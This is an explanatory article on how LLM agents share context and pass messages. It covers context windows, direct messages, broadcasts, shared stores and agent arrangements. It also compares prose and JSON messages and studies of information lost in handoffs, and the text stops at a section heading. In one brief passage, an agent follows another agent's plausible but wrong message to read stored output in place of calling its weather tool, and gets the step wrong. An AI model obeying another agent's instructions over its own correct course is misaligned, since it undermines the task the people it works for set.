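# Communication and shared context among LLM agents, and the protocols for keeping them in step

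## Agents, context windows and the ways agents pass information

A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next, and it can use that skill to answer questions, write reports or produce computer code. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task with many steps. Several agents working on related tasks make up a multi-agent system. Companies use these systems to search the web, write and review software and answer customers. The agents cannot see one another's working text, so they must communicate what they find to the agents that need it.

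### What an agent is

For some years, people used the word "agent" to mean different things. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of it on Twitter, had a model sort them into 13 groups, and settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same wording in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

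A tool is a function, such as a web search, a computer command or a file edit, that the model can call by writing a request in a set form. The program around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then calls another tool or gives its final answer.

Between two runs the model keeps nothing. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, call a bare LLM a stateless response generator: it has no lasting memory, it cannot act on anything outside itself, and it has only the knowledge it picked up in training. What looks like memory in an agent is the doing of the surrounding program, which stores the text and feeds it back in. Qi and colleagues write the loop down formally. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory state mₜ. It picks out the relevant context, cₜ =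 φ(xₜ, mₜ), reasons and plans with it, chooses an action uₜ, and gets back a tool result oₜ. The memory then takes in the whole step:

mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

In a multi-agent system, each agent has its own memory m. Information from another agent's memory can enter the right-hand side only through x or o.

### What the context window holds

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb for English, that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The ratio depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words for older Claude models but only about 555,000 for those since Claude Opus 4.7, which split the same text into smaller pieces.

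The context window is all the text that a model can refer to when it writes its next output, including that output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message, tool results, images, documents, descriptions of the available tools, and everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Every model in the lineup in Anthropic's *Models overview* has a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

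A person typing questions will rarely fill the context window, but an agent can, because each file it opens and each page it fetches stays there. The program sends the whole window through the model again at every turn. Accuracy also falls as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. When the window is nearly full, the program can compact it by asking the model to summarize everything so far and continuing from the summary alone. Compaction may drop details, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later, but this helps only if the notes contain what it needs.

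An agent's trace is the full record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A trace can be much longer than the context window because it keeps what compaction removes. Developers read traces to find out why an agent failed, but other agents do not normally see them.

### Why an agent does not know what another has learned

Anthropic explains that everything a Claude model knows either entered the model in training or is in the current context, and the same is true of any LLM. Because training ends before the job begins, whatever an agent learns on the job is in its own context window. Another agent can get that information only if somebody sends it or if the other agent looks it up. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, it arrives as an observation x or as a tool result o.

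This holds even when one agent creates another. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with agents, has an experimental feature in which one session, the lead, starts several others and works with them as a team. Each new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt written by the lead. But Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* states, "The lead's conversation history does not carry over." Two agents that run on the same model have the same general knowledge, such as how dates are formatted, but neither knows which files the other has just opened.

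### Why developers split a job anyway

This isolation is one reason to use several agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that must look up an order while it works out why a product has failed. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's window, nearly all of them useless for the diagnosis, and they stay there and distract the model. If a second agent does the lookup, the first receives only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The full history stays in the second agent's window, where it does no harm because that agent has finished its task.

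Several agents can also work at the same time. If Anthropic's research system had to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent would go through the companies one by one. A group of agents can divide up the companies and together read far more than would fit in one context window.

The last reason to use several agents is that different parts of a job may have different owners. A company's security staff may run one agent that sorts incoming alerts, another that investigates suspicious network traffic and a third that looks into stolen passwords. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), separate teams can then build and release these agents independently. An agent with a narrow job also has fewer tools to choose from. One that handles only customer records needs about ten, while a single agent for the whole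 company might have to choose among forty. And when each agent has its own set of files, agents don't overwrite each other's edits.

### A small example: the server, the client and the tests

Take an online shop whose server answers questions about orders. One of the fields it returns is the delivery date. So far the server has sent that date as 03/04/2026, which a British reader takes for 3 April and an American for March 4. Three agents share the job of putting this right:

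- Agent A changes the server, so that it returns 2026-04-03 instead.
- Agent B writes the client, the program on the customer's phone that reads the date and displays it.
- Agent C writes the tests, which should fail if the server sends a wrong date or the client misreads a right one.

All three rely on one specification file, which lists every field the server returns and the format of each. At the start, the file still gives the old date format, and Agent A has to update it.

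Anthropic lists a change that spans frontend (the client), backend (the server) and tests, with a separate agent for each, among the strongest uses of a team. But it also says that dividing work by type, with one agent writing features and another writing their tests, is often counterproductive, because the test-writer does not know why the code was written as it was. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the interface between server and client is well defined, so that agents can work on both at once, and if the tester checks only outward behaviour, which requires no knowledge of the code. Both conditions depend on the specification file. If it is correct and all three agents have the right version, they hardly need to communicate.

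An artifact is a document, file or other result that agents produce and others read, such as the specification, A's server code or C's tests.

### Three ways to pass information

Agent A can send agent B a direct message saying that the delivery date is now written year-month-day. In a Claude Code team, each agent has a mailbox, a file on the user's computer where other agents' messages are added as entries. When the software reads the file, it discards entries that do not fit the message format. It reports a message as sent only once the entry is in the file, which confirms that the message arrived but not how B's model will interpret it. The software also tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session, not the user, so that one agent cannot give another permission on the user's behalf. One weakness of direct messages is that A must work out who needs them. If A writes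 to B but forgets C, the tests will still check for the old format.

A broadcast goes to everyone, so A does not have to decide who needs the message. Claude Code teams have no special command for broadcasting, so an agent sends a separate message to each recipient. Broadcasts can fill context windows quickly. If ten agents each broadcast one 500-token update, the recipients take in 45,000 tokens in total, most of them probably about matters that do not concern them. Early versions of Anthropic's research system had this problem, with agents distracting each other by sending too many updates. Developers often use a narrower form, the message bus, in which agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers each message to the subscribers of its topic. B and C would hear about changes to the server's fields, while an agent working on the shop's logo would not. Anthropic notes that if the router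 puts a message under the wrong topic, the system fails silently, because the message never reaches the agent that needed it and nothing crashes.

The remaining way to pass information is through a shared store, which is a file system, database or message board that several agents read and write. Agent A edits the specification there, and B and C read it when they need it. A doesn't have to guess who will want the information, and it takes up no room in the other agents' windows until they read it. The helpers in Anthropic's research system can save long results to a store and pass on only a short reference, which also avoids the errors introduced when one agent retells another's work. Claude Code teams keep their task list in a shared store too. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. Agents claim tasks, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same one. But an ordinary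 file doesn't alert B when A changes it, so B sees the change only if it reads the file again.

In practice, developers combine these methods. For example, agent A would edit the specification and then send B and C a short message saying that it has changed and where to find it.

### Three arrangements of agents

The developer's arrangement of the agents determines which of them can pass information to each other. In the most common starting point, which Anthropic recommends for most uses, a lead agent divides and assigns the work, and helper agents each do one part and report back. In Anthropic's research system, the lead makes a plan and saves it outside its context window in case the window overflows. It then starts several helpers, each with its own question, waits for them all to finish, reads their findings, and either starts more helpers or writes the answer. The helpers do not talk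 to each other. In the shop, A would report the new date format to the lead, and B and C would learn of it only if the lead saw that it mattered to them.

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. The research system ends with such a step, when the lead passes its report and the documents to a separate agent that only adds the citations. A chain is simple to follow and suits work that has a natural order, but each agent depends on its predecessor's account. If A, B and C worked in a chain, C would know only what B passed on about the server change.

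Peers can message each other directly. In a Claude Code team, for example, any member can message any other by name, so B can ask A about the date. Some peer systems have no coordinator, only a shared store that every agent reads and writes. If one agent stops, the others can carry on.

Few real systems use only one arrangement. A Claude Code team works as a group of peers but has a fixed lead that creates the tasks, and the research system has a lead with helpers but finishes as a chain. Qi and colleagues sort arrangements into centralised, distributed and hybrid, and many systems are hybrids. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* describes two sample systems, a fixed team and a lead that keeps working while its helpers run. Both use the same messaging system, with an inbox for every agent.

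### How the date change can go wrong

Whatever the arrangement, a one-line change to a date leaves plenty of room for error:

- A tells B that the server "now uses standard dates", and no software can check which format B's model takes that to mean.
- A hands over a summary of its finished work, and the summary leaves out that orders still on their way have no delivery date at all.
- A's model works out a good deal about the server that never appears in the words it sends, and B's model has to work it out afresh.
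- A has found that the server will drop the old format on Friday and B that some phones will not update until Monday, and neither fact looks alarming without the other.
- B read the specification before A edited it, and goes on writing the client from the old copy in its window.
- A and C edit the specification at the same moment, and the second save wipes out the first.
- B replies "understood" and then writes a client for the wrong format.
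- Different companies built the three agents, which therefore have no common way to find each other, send a task or report that it is done.
- The agents do keep in step, and spend more tokens on it than a single agent would have spent on the whole job.

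## Why prose messages are harder to manage than structured data

When agent A changes the date format on the server, it has to tell agent B. The message may never arrive, B's software may be unable to parse it, or, even if it parses, B may understand it differently than A intended.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats delivery, form and meaning as separate layers of communication. Delivery requires that the message reach the receiver complete and in order. Form requires that both sides agree on its layout, so that a program can pick out the parts. Meaning requires that both sides understand it the same way. A human travel agent told to "book a flight to Springfield" would ask whether the customer means the one in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts, but software can receive and parse that instruction correctly and still buy the wrong ticket. Most of the 18 published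 protocols the paper compares handle delivery and form much better than meaning.

### One handoff written two ways

Here is what A might write to B in prose:

> The server change is done. Delivery dates now come back in the standard format, and some orders may not have one yet. You can go ahead with the client.

And here is the same news in JSON, a plain-text notation for data with named fields:

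```json
{
  "schema_version": 2,
  "message_type": "field_changed",
  "sender": "agent-a",
  "receiver": "agent-b",
  "field": "delivery_date",
  "format": "YYYY-MM-DD",
  "can_be_empty": true
}
```

The developer writes a schema once, for all messages of this kind:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["schema_version", "message_type", "sender",
               "receiver", "field", "format", "can_be_empty"],
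  "properties": {
    "schema_version": { "const": 2 },
    "message_type":   { "enum": ["field_changed", "field_removed"] },
    "sender":         { "type": "string" },
    "receiver":       { "type": "string" },
    "field":          { "type": "string" },
    "format":         { "enum": ["YYYY-MM-DD", "DD/MM/YYYY", "MM/DD/YYYY"] },
    "can_be_empty":   { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
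}
```

A validator, an ordinary program with no language model in it, compares each message with the schema before B's model reads it. It rejects the message if A omits `can_be_empty`, sets it to `"sometimes"` instead of true or false, or writes the message for version 1 of the schema. It also rejects `"format": "standard"`, which contains the word that makes the prose version risky. A gets the error while the facts are still in its context window, so it can correct and resend the message.

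The validator cannot catch a date that is well formed but wrong. A parcel due in Tokyo at 08:00 on 4 April is due at 23:00 on 3 April in UTC. If the server stores times in UTC and drops the hour, it returns 2026-04-03, and the customer waits at home on the wrong day. The developer could add a required `time_zone` field so that the validator would catch its absence, but only after somebody had thought of time zones. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues count units and time zones as matters of meaning. Similarly, a schema can list what a tool named `book_flight` accepts, but it cannot ensure that caller and provider agree on what a booking involves.

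### How often valid messages are wrong

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four open-weight models turn 300 restaurant orders in plain English into JSON, and a program compared each result with the known correct order. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced schema-valid JSON every time but got only 83.0% of the orders right. When the provider's software enforced the schema, the figure was 81.3%, a difference well within chance. Qwen3-30B's JSON was also valid every time, but only about 31% of its orders were right. For "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", it ordered two bowls with avocado. Li's scoring is strict (a missing default size counts as an error) and stronger models would do better, but no schema validator could have distinguished these wrong orders from right ones.

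Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 complied with the schema 99.97% of the time. Even so, among models with more than 97% compliance, between 17% and 31% of values were wrong. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes another failure, in which the model copies every value correctly and attaches some of them to the wrong record. In the shop, for example, a correct delivery date would appear under another customer's order.

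Damage in delivery can also change a message's meaning. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed the messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% where a message had lost part of its content. Such a message still parses, and the next agent carries on with incomplete evidence. A schema helps if the missing part is a required field, but a list that has lost one of its ten rows will usually pass.

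### What goes wrong with prose

The most obvious problem with prose is ambiguity. One programmer may take "the standard format" to mean year-month-day, while another takes it to mean whatever the rest of the company uses. Putting the sentence inside JSON does not remove the ambiguity. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correctly formed message whose text field reads "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday." New York has several airports, and people disagree about which day "next Tuesday" is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 456 traces with a failure of communication or deliberation. In 98 of them, the agents had different interpretations of the task, the question or its terms.

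Prose also lets the sender leave things out without noticing. A wrote that some orders "may not have" a delivery date, but didn't say whether the field comes back empty or is missing altogether. A wrote the server code, so the answer is in its context window and nothing prompts it to state it. A required field forces the sender to give an answer, although that answer may still be wrong.

The wording of a prose message also varies from run to run. A model normally picks each token with some randomness, so the same agent with the same facts may write "the standard format" in one run and "ISO dates" in another. A program that searches for one phrase will break when the agent uses the other. B's model will handle either phrase, though perhaps differently, and a developer who has tested the handoff once has tested only one of the messages A might send.

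Developers cannot easily check whether two sentences say the same thing. Software can compare two JSON messages field by field, but comparing two paragraphs takes a person or another model, and the model costs money and makes mistakes. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured how well agents pass on facts. Searching the messages for the original strings undercounted the facts that agents had kept, by as much as 8.3 percentage points for one format, because it missed facts they had rewritten. Zeng therefore had a strong model read every message and answer twelve questions about it, and a program checked the answers.

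Finally, a sentence has no version number. Suppose A later decides that the server should return the hour as well, and writes to B again. If B finds both messages in its notes, nothing in the text shows which one is current. The `schema_version` field above solves only part of this, because it identifies the layout of the message, not the state of the server. A would also have to include the revision number of the specification file. Fleming and colleagues at Cisco propose versioned names for the vocabulary too, such as `travel:v2.1`, so that two agents can confirm they are using the same definitions.

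*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that engineers at GitHub attribute the unreliability of prose handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability". Missing structure is a persuasive explanation, but capability seems to matter too. In Li's test, even the wrong orders were fully structured, and the stronger model got far more orders right.

### Whether to send anything, and to whom

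Before A chooses its words, it has to choose whether to write at all. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with this earlier choice. An agent that is ready for its next step can act on its own, yield, or send a record to a particular recipient. If it chooses wrongly, the message can be fluent and schema-valid and still do harm. The paper defines five such failures, which in the shop might look like this:

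- Relevance–value confusion: A tells B that the new server code is easier to read. The news concerns B's work but changes nothing that B will do.
- Generic-informativeness false negative: A keeps back the fact that some dates are empty, because in general it is a small piece of news. For B it decides whether the client crashes.
- Proposal or shortlist loss: A's software draws up a few candidate messages and picks the best, but the useful one was never on the list.
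- Context aliasing: two situations look the same to A and call for different choices. From its own window, A cannot tell whether B has already written the code that reads the date.
- Wording leakage: two phrasings that a parser treats as the same record lead the recipient to do different things.

In the proposed repair, software first drops only the messages it can certify as useless. It then compares sending each remaining message with acting or yielding, by expected value minus cost. Finally, it delivers a standard record, so that the phrasing cannot steer the recipient. In controlled tests, choosing messages by their effect on the recipient's decision beat choosing the most informative ones, and allowing bundles of records recovered value that the single top candidate missed. Small synthetic examples show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are.

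*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a trace in which an agent did worse with a message from another agent than without one. The agent had to find the current temperature and had one weather tool. On its own, it correctly chose that tool. When a second agent sent it a tidy JSON message saying that the tool had already run and that it should read the stored output instead, the first agent followed the advice and got the step wrong. The advice was plausible because the log listed an earlier call to a weather search.

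### The case for prose

Suppose A then discovers that orders more than two years old come from an archive that still returns the old date format. The schema has no field for this, and its last line forbids extra fields. A must either break the schema or leave out the fact that B most needs, whereas a prose message could include it in one sentence.

A schema can hold only the kinds of information its author planned for, and developers use language models largely for work that can't be fully planned in advance. Agent languages of the 1990s had formal vocabularies with carefully defined meanings, but Yuan and colleagues consider them too rigid for open-ended use.

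Many designs therefore include prose inside a structured message. The sample schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has typed fields for the sender, receiver, time and kind of message (such as a request, a proposal or a report of failure), but the content is free text. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) requires only the content, its format, and a subformat such as "English". *MASBench* (2026), a test of agents that each see part of a simulated world, uses more structure. One line gives the sender's position and goal, and another gives an observation that the software has checked against the evidence. The model then adds one short sentence, and the software rejects any coordinates or quantities that the model has made up.

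An envelope of this kind helps with delivery and sorting, but the prose inside is as hard to check as before, and about as long. *LDP* (2026) found that wrapping text in the JSON of A2A, a published standard for messages between agents, reduced the token count by 7%. Replacing the text with typed fields for the task, the instruction and the expected output reduced it by 37%, with no significant difference in the quality of the results.

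### Experiments that compare formats

Zeng tested how each format affects the facts in a message as it passes through several agents. Each message held twelve made-up facts, such as who owns a software ticket or which port a server uses. Six agents in a chain each rewrote the message they received, keeping the same format. The formats were free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, JSON with six fixed keys, and two kinds of short structured lines.

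DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six handoffs in every format. With instructed prose it kept all of them, using 143 tokens per message against 194 for JSON. The format made a large difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. With instructed prose, the share of facts kept fell from 96.2% to 81.7%. JSON started at only 80.0%, because the small model lost facts when converting prose to fields, but it lost only 4.7 points over the remaining handoffs, while free prose lost 21.8. A likely reason is that JSON gives each fact a fixed key, which survives rewriting.

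Zeng also planted an error, replacing one person's name with another's halfway down the chain. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and in 97% of those using JSON. A format that preserves facts also preserves mistakes. The agents had instructions to pass everything on, so the results are weak evidence about handoffs in which the sender summarizes.

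*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) tests whether the format of agents' messages affects how many problems a team solves. It compares free prose, prose in a few fixed slots (status, evidence, confidence, next step), and JSON whose slots allow only a limited set of values. Two automatic tuning methods, GEPA and MIPRO, then rewrote the agents' instructions to suit each format. The scores below are average percentages over four arrangements of agents and two benchmarks, one of questions that need evidence from several Wikipedia passages and one of programming problems.

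| Message format | Default instructions | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Prose in fixed slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON with limited values | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Prose scored highest before tuning, but the structured formats improved most with tuning. This would make sense if models have to learn to use a structured format but can already write prose. However, the averages differ by only a few points, and individual results changed by between −6 and +20 points after tuning. Nearly all the gain came from the Wikipedia questions. The programming tests check the code, whatever message format the agents used.

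### What it costs to force a format

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or use software that blocks any token that would break the format as the model writes. Either can make the answer worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats, with and without blocking. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 combinations and rose significantly in 4. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

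*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse, that asking for JSON barely lowered scores and blocking caused the losses. On school-level word problems, blocking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. The two studies used different problems, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points when asked for JSON and a total of 15.6 when blocking was added, so both steps lowered that model's score. No single figure for the loss from JSON will hold for all models.

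Much of the loss seems to come from leaving the model no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on hard mathematics. When the interface forced it to answer with a function call, it filled in the arguments without any working, and its accuracy fell to 10%. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the method used roughly twice as many tokens.

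These experiments had one model solve a problem inside the required format. An agent like A usually reasons first and reports afterwards, which is close to the two-call method, so a short structured report should do little harm to a capable model's performance. The risk is greater for the small models that developers use to save money. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a schema on such models made more outputs valid but shifted their errors into answers that were valid and wrong. Those errors are harder to detect than malformed messages.

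### Agora: prose for rare exchanges, routines for frequent ones

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents should not have to settle on one format, because no single format can carry all kinds of content while needing little computing power and little work to set up. Prose can carry any content, but a language model must run at both ends of each message. A fixed interface needs little computing power, but a programmer must build it for each purpose.

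In the Agora system, two agents that have never dealt with each other begin in prose. If they keep repeating the same kind of exchange, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what each field means. Each agent can then have its model write a routine, a small ordinary program that handles those messages from then on. The agents refer to the document by its hash, a short code computed from its text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the hash also serves as a version number, which prose messages lack. If a routine fails or something unusual comes up, the agents go back to prose.

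In one demonstration, an agent that books guided tours in London asks a weather agent for forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, they agree that the request will contain a location and a date, and that the reply will give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather. An exchange in prose cost $0.020 on average. Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines to handle its messages cost $0.043, which the agents recovered on the third use. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 when they used only prose. Most of that saving comes from handling requests without running a language model, which shorter messages alone would not make possible. The saving also depends on requests repeating, and in this demonstration a few agents sent a large share of them.

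Agora did less well in later comparisons. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran the same agents and tasks over four protocols, Agora, A2A, ACP and ANP. With 1,000 requests in a queue, Agora took 13.14 seconds per request on average and ACP took 9.66. When three of eight agents were repeatedly shut down, teams using A2A kept 98.85% of their earlier rate of finding answers, and teams using Agora kept 81.29%, the lowest of the four. ProtocolBench measures success, speed, message size and recovery, but not the cost of running the models, which Agora had reduced.

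According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), most protocols fix one or more schemas in advance, and only Agora and ANP let agents work out a new one while they run. Fleming and colleagues propose something in between. Before two agents start work, they compare lists of the versioned vocabularies each supports and commit to one, and the receiver asks about any term the vocabulary leaves open.

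## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

A handoff passes a task, along with some of the sender's context, from one agent to another. Suppose agent A has spent an hour on the shop's server and agent B now has to finish the job. A changed the date format, found that orders still on their way have no delivery date, and tried a fix that broke the refunds page, then undid it. A schema can ensure that A's message to B is well formed, but the developer still has to decide how much of what A did and learned the message should include.

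### Four ways to hand over context

The shortest handoff is the task sentence alone, such as "Finish changing the delivery dates to year-month-day", which takes about a dozen tokens. B can see the files as A left them, but doesn't know why A changed them, which tests A ran, or that the obvious fix breaks refunds.

Helper agents often start in roughly this position, so the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends telling each one the exact question, the files and tools it may use, the form of the answer, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A lead agent can also attach background files. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematical physics into computer-checked proofs. Its lead agent may give a helper a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. This knowledge is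 easy to lose because a failed attempt usually isn't recorded in the finished files.

A summary costs a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. It drops whatever its writer thought unimportant or did not understand.

With retrieval, A's full record goes into a file or database, and B looks up the parts it needs. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a new agent reads short files on the current state, past decisions and open tasks, then fetches selected parts of the log. The log keeps everything, but B has to know what to look for. If nothing in the short files connects dates with refunds, B has no reason to search for refunds.

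A copy of the full trace gives B everything that A read and wrote, including every dead end, but some of A's reasoning may be missing. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) handed tasks from one company's model to another's. GPT-5.6 Sol does not expose its full reasoning, so the next model received its actions without the thinking behind them.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m tokens of use, because one agent writes it and another reads it. This undercounts a long handoff, because the receiving agent's model rereads the message at every turn. Over twenty turns, a 22,000-token trace adds 440,000 input tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text.

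In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had an agent start on 75 real software problems, interrupted it at 181 points, and had a second agent continue from the same files. They varied only the account of the earlier work that the second agent received. The table gives the results when both agents ran on the same Qwen model.

| What the second agent received besides the files | Median opening prompt (characters) | Prompt tokens over the whole run | Tasks solved |
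|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7,200 | 1,630,000 | 46.4% |
| Prose summary | 9,800 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Summary in fixed fields | 10,000 | 660,000 | 50.8% |
| Full trace | 87,000 | 811,000 | 52.5% |

The shortest handoff used the most tokens overall, because the second agent had to reopen files and rerun tests to relearn what the first had found. A summary that added about 650 tokens to the opening prompt saved about a million tokens later. The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller, and for the two summaries it was within chance. A second agent running on Devstral gained more, solving 34.3% of the tasks with no account of the earlier work, 43.6% with a prose summary and 49.2% with the full trace.

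Li and colleagues tested retrieval, which KC and Budathoki did not. They had a small Qwen model hand long programming tasks to the much stronger Kimi K3 about 30% of the way through. Kimi solved 47.8% of the tasks, at $7.77 per task, when the whole history was copied into its context window. It solved 62.0%, at $4.45 per task, when the history was in a log file it could search.

### The data-processing inequality

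Information theory sets a limit on all of these methods. Let X be what somebody wants to know, such as how the delivery-date field should behave, let Y be agent A's context, and let Z be the message A writes. Suppose that A writes only from its context and has no other access to the truth, so that Z depends on X only through Y. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. So when agent A hands work to another agent, its message cannot contain more information about the right answer than A's context did, however well A writes it.

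The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because a message made from Y adds nothing about X for somebody who already has Y. So I(X; Y) exceeds I(X; Z) by I(X; Y | Z), which is never negative. This difference is the loss in the handoff, which is what somebody who had read the message could still learn about X from A's context.

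Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to agents and give a more practical version of the argument. An ideal agent with the full context could write the message for itself and then decide as the recipient would, so it can always do at least as well as the recipient.

The limit applies only to what B learns from A's message. B can also read the server code and run the tests, and what it learns that way doesn't depend on A's wording. KC and Budathoki's second agents solved nearly half the tasks this way, with no account of the earlier work.

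### What happens to a text over many handoffs

Losses compound when work passes through several agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task has 20 requirements and each independently survives a handoff with probability 0.95. All 20 survive one handoff with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. After five handoffs, each requirement has survived with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so about 15.5 of the 20 remain on average. The chance that all 20 remain is about 0.6%.

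*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a small experiment in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly, in a different style each time (such as for teenagers or with humour), and tried to answer the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

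GPT-3.5's age and its instructions, which asked for a new style rather than a faithful copy, probably both made the loss worse. In Zeng's test, a strong model told to pass on every fact kept nearly all of them over six handoffs. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used repeated translation, also found that distortion built up, and that restrictive prompts and less random word choice reduced it.

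*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a 195-word story about a city renovating its libraries. The prompt told each agent to share "the important parts" with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details remained after 100 relays. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. By then the text was much shorter, and it changed little afterward. The illustration above would predict about nine details after 20 relays, much as in the experiment, but practically none after 100. Real chains seem to settle on a short text that each agent can pass on almost whole.

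The city's name survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and hedges were lost first. Half of the hedges were gone after a single relay. In a second experiment, ten versions of the same claim, from very tentative to absolutely certain, all drifted towards the same moderate confidence. Agents handing over work depend on wording that shows how certain a claim is. If A writes that the refunds page "probably" reads the delivery date, and the message reaches B through several other agents, B can't tell from the wording whether A had checked.

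### Summaries of summaries

In those relays the first text contained all the facts, but agents often hand over work they are still trying to understand. Liu (2026) tested that case in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by building 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player has to work out that two lamps show the correct settings for two dials. An agent with no help fails. With a note of at most 300 characters from the designer, even the weakest of the six models tested almost always wins, so 300 characters are enough to state the rules.

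Liu then compared four ways of playing a game eight times, which differ in what the player knows about earlier rounds. These are the average scores of gpt-6.1-sol, out of 5, over the last four rounds of the ten games in which handoffs hurt it most:

- One agent plays every round and remembers everything: 4.24.
- A new agent plays each round and receives the full record of earlier rounds: 4.29.
- A new agent plays each round and receives a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record: 3.47.
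- A new agent plays each round and receives a 300-character note, whose writer saw only the previous note and the latest round: 1.65.

Changing the agent caused no loss. Condensing the record into a short note lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the one before lost a further 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra, a stronger model, and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. The loss was much smaller over all 56 games, because many were easy enough to work out in a round or two.

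According to Liu, a rule that takes several rounds to see first appears as odd observations that nobody can yet interpret. The writer leaves these out of its note, so the next agent cannot compare them with its own. Telling the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, but a note five times as long did, probably because it had room for raw observations.

The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real software work would be as large. But the remedy is easy to try. Developers can keep the full record outside the context window and have the model write every new summary from it, whereas systems that keep a running summary fold each new stretch of work into the last summary.

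### Cognition's case for sharing everything

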